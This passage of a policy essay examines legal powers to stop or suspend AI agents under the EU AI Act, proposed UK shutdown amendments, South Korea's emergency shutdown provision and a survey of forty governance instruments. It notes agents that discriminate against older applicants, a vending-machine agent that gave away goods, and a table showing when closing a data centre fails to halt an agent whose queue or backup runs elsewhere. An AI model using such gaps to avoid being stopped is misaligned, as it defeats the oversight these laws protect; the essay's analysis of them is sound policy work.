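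The duties in Articles 20 and 26 also complement each other. Suppose 500 employers use a company's agent to rank job applicants, and the company discovers that the agent marks down older people. If the company hosts the agent, it can disable the agent for all 500 at once. If the employers installed the agent on their own machines, the company can only tell them to stop using it. But each employer that receives the warning then has reason to believe the agent poses a risk to fundamental rights, and must itself suspend use.

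### Is the invoicing agent high-risk?

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. It is also normally high-risk if its intended use falls in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education, hiring or the administration of justice. Sending invoices fits neither description, so these four articles don't require anyone to give the firm's agent a stop button or to suspend it.

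Gardhouse and colleagues open with an agent that failed in a similar way. Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine, and the model sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. An improved version did much better at Anthropic, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

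It is reasonable to regulate a system that screens job applicants more strictly than a vending machine, but an agent's purpose is a poor guide to how much money it can lose. An invoicing agent with full access to a company's bank account could bankrupt the company without counting as high-risk.

An agent's purpose can also change quickly, without any change to its code. If the owner asks the invoicing agent to sort 40 job applications and pick the best five, it is doing high-risk work. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three unstated assumptions: people can define a system's limits when they deploy it, its risks stay fairly stable, and each party has a clear role. All three are doubtful for software that accepts any task someone types.

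### Who counts as the provider

If the firm keeps using its agent to rank applicants, it is probably both the provider and the deployer, because it assembled the agent and put it into service for its own use. The ten-person firm would then have to design the stop control, document the system, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, and correct it if it doesn't. If the agent began rejecting people unfairly, the firm would have a duty to inform the provider, which would be the firm itself.

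Buying a finished agent wouldn't necessarily avoid this. If the firm bought a general office agent and turned it into a recruitment tool, Article 25 would make the firm the provider. The original provider would have to supply information and reasonable technical help, unless it had clearly specified, for example in the terms of sale, that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The firm could then have to do the work without that help.

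The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under its bans or transparency rules. The scaffold's maintainers published a general tool, so the high-risk rules probably don't apply to them. A scaffold without a model may not be an AI system, since the Act defines one as a system that infers how to generate outputs. But the exemption doesn't cover the firm when it uses the scaffold for hiring, and it wouldn't cover maintainers who released a version specifically for ranking applicants, even for free.

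Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models. The firm would therefore be entitled to an agreement with its two model providers, which can't stop its queue, but not with the open-source developers who wrote its stop command. It would have to test that command itself. The exemption is fair to volunteers and, like the Cyber Resilience Act, leaves most of the work to whoever uses free code in a product.

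None of these four articles applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. High-risk systems already in use by those dates are largely exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A firm that set up a hiring agent in November 2027 could run it for some time without a proper stop control. How long will depend largely on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change, since a firm that rents its model will eventually have to replace it.

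### What the Act lacks for agents

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's oversight rules are poorly suited to systems designed to run largely without people. A stop button helps only if someone is there to press it, and the invented firm's office is empty for 76% of the week. The Act would suit agents better if it also required automatic limits, such as a pause after 50 invoices in an hour.

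They also find that agents widen the gaps between what each party knows. The model provider knows how its model behaves in tests, while the firm knows the correct prices and which accounts the agent can reach. The duties to correct or suspend a system depend on someone having reason to think there is a problem, and each party may have only part of the evidence.

Public enforcement is probably the weakest part for agents. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, while the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents blur this division and could delay intervention. If a hiring agent starts rejecting every applicant over 50, the fault could be in the model, the scaffold or the firm's instructions, and nobody may know which until someone compares the logs. Until then, each authority could reasonably think the case belongs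 to the other.

The formal procedure is also slow. A national authority has to investigate first. If it finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it can give the company up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw the system. An agent running day and night at 20 actions a minute could take 604,800 actions in those three weeks. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that regulators who check only from time to time lack the tools to intervene in what an agent is doing. They also doubt that governments have enough technical staff and worry that companies' influence over standards could weaken the requirements.

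The Act does more about deliberate misuse, mainly through a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models that includes extensive misuse prevention and cybersecurity measures. These measures suit model providers, who can see suspicious requests. They would not help with an agent when neither its operator nor its model intends harm.

Even so, the Act sensibly gives deployers the duty to suspend a system, since a deployer can usually halt its own agent in seconds without waiting for a regulator. The larger problem is that the duty covers so few agents, and that the Act does not require email and payments companies to hold an agent's work if the deployer fails to act.

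### Britain's proposed last-resort powers

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Members of both Houses of Parliament have instead tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as health, energy and drinking water.

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the first version. Sobel (2026), in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that they use or deploy. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

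- Something has compromised the security or operation of a computer system that the bill covers.
- An AI system caused this or contributed to it.
- The result could well be a catastrophe, meaning large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The invented firm's invoices would not come close to meeting this test. An agent that was shutting down hospital computers across the country might.

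Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. The American federal bill has no exercises or conditions for restarting, though both are good ideas.

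Enforcement is less well designed. Failing to make the required preparations would be a crime, but the clause doesn't expressly make it a crime to ignore the shutdown order itself. The clause attaches notice and the right to go to court to a separate set of enforcement powers, such as closing premises, and lets the notice come after the action. Computer Weekly describes stronger protections, reporting that operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court.

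Eleven other MPs from several parties backed Sobel, as did the campaign group Control AI. According to UK Parliament's official page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the Commons completed its work on the bill on 16 June 2026. The bill went to the House of Lords without the clause.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a new version there with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. Their text, published in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), covers AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. It puts duties on the companies that deploy these systems as well as on data-centre operators. Anyone who failed to prepare could face up to two years in prison.

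Including AI companies is a clear improvement, because a model provider can withdraw one model without cutting off everyone else in a building. But the drafting needs correcting, because Clement-Jones's version adds a subsection without updating the later references. As a result, the right to notice now refers to the list of criminal penalties.

Clement-Jones also proposed letting the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, set safety standards for certain frontier systems and require a company to suspend a system that fails them. This could prevent some emergencies, whereas the last-resort power would apply only after something had gone wrong.

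### Why the government resisted

The Cabinet Office rejected the shutdown power in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes a BBC report, the office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model there would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that the power would offer little protection against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

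This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to control AI worldwide, but a weak one against having a switch for systems in Britain. Control AI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, gave two uses for it that the government's reasons don't address: stopping cyberattacks run from British data centres, and stopping the development of a dangerous system in Britain.

The AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October that officials were planning how to respond when agents cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government would have to find out quickly what had happened, contain the risks and help those affected. It was also considering how the bill could deal with loss of control, for instance through reports of near misses.

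A week later, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and ministers would consult industry on detailed rules later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes much broader powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and sanction them if they refuse. The developer of a foreign model could become a "critical supplier" under the bill if an energy company used the model.

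Smith objects that Parliament would have little time to examine such wide powers, and that regulation already delays access to new models. Smith cites research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The complaint about scrutiny is fair, because a late amendment gets much less debate than the rest of a bill. The delays are a real drawback too, but better information about incidents could help officials find an agent's operator sooner. In July, Hugging Face stopped the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI didn't discover that they were its own until days later.

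In late October, the bill was still in the Lords. Smith expected peers to debate the new clause on Monday 26 October, at the last stage for substantial amendments. The Commons would then have to agree to any changes the Lords made.

### A data-centre order when the model is abroad

Suppose an agent is disrupting British hospitals badly enough to justify an order, and the minister closes one British data centre. The closure's effect on the agent depends on where the agent's parts are.

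| Scaffold's host | Model | What closing the data centre stops |
|---|---|---|
| In the British data centre | United States | The loop and the queue, along with every other customer's work in the building |
| United States | In the British data centre | New decisions, until the gateway switches to another provider; the queue keeps running |
| In the British data centre | In the same data centre | Both, until a copy of the scaffold starts elsewhere |
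| United States | United States | Nothing |

The order works best in the first case. Even though the model is abroad, stopping the host stops the agent, at least until the operator restarts it from a backup in another country. But freezing one virtual machine would also stop the agent, without closing a building that may hold the hospitals' own records.

If both parts are abroad, Clement-Jones's version could still help, because its definition of an AI provider doesn't require the company to be in Britain. A foreign company with British staff and customers would probably obey an order, but it could stop only new decisions made with its own model. The hospitals could do more by revoking the agent's credentials and refusing its requests.

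Another government proposal would give orders to the customer instead of the supplier. In August, Baroness Lloyd of Effra put forward amendments on "vendor-related directions". According to UK Parliament, a minister could order certain organisations, such as providers of essential services, to restrict, disable or remove a product from a supplier anywhere in the world if it could threaten national security.

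This would be a good way to stop a hospital from using its own faulty agent, since the hospital controls the credentials and probably the scaffold. It would not stop an attacker's agent. It might also be slow, because the minister would normally have to consult the organisation and the supplier first, unless doing so would harm national security.

Dependence on foreign models also carries the opposite risk, that another country could shut them off. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, who welcomes the proposed powers but says that Britain's reliance on foreign technology already gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. Boost would gain if more customers bought British services, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June supports his point. An American order took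 the model away from British users too, and British ministers had no say in the decision.

### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea has had a more general shutdown provision since 2020, in its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The Act defines an emergency shutdown as urgently stopping, from outside, "intelligent information technology" or a service that uses it. Under Article 60, the head of any central government agency may request one when it is necessary to prevent urgent danger to someone's life or body. Anyone who develops or uses the technology, or provides the service, can receive the request and must comply unless they have a good reason not to.

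This covers far more parties than the American and British proposals. It has no revenue threshold and doesn't require a catastrophe. An agency could send a request to a model provider, a hosted agent service or a ten-person firm that runs its own agent. Including users is useful because the operator is often the only party that can stop the scaffold and its queue.

The invented firm's invoices don't endanger anyone's life, so no agency could use the provision to stop them. The provision would better fit an agent that let a connected oven overheat in someone's home. But to prevent harm, an official would have to learn about the oven, find out who runs the agent and reach them within minutes. The provision is more likely to help with a fault that affects many homes over several days.

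Allowing refusal for a good reason is sensible because an abrupt halt can be dangerous. If an agent were controlling a patient's ventilator, its operator should be able to arrange a replacement before switching it off. But Article 60 does not specify what counts as a good reason, or which company the agency should ask first when several each control part of an agent. If the agency asked only the model provider, the provider could comply fully while the agent's queued actions continued.

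### What forty laws and guidelines leave out

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping AI. American state laws on AI, for instance, mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, and don't give anyone the power to interrupt a system.

A law about disclosing risks may do its job well without a shutdown power, so the count alone doesn't show that 33 of the instruments are defective. Governments can also sometimes get a pause without such a power. In June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to, although no law required the delay. But such requests depend on the company's goodwill.

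More troubling, Perez found that none of the seven binding instruments fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may resume. At the invented firm, a model provider that received a shutdown order might have no duty to warn the second provider or the email company. The owner could delete the rented machine and its records, or freeze it and later restart it without anyone having to check the prices.
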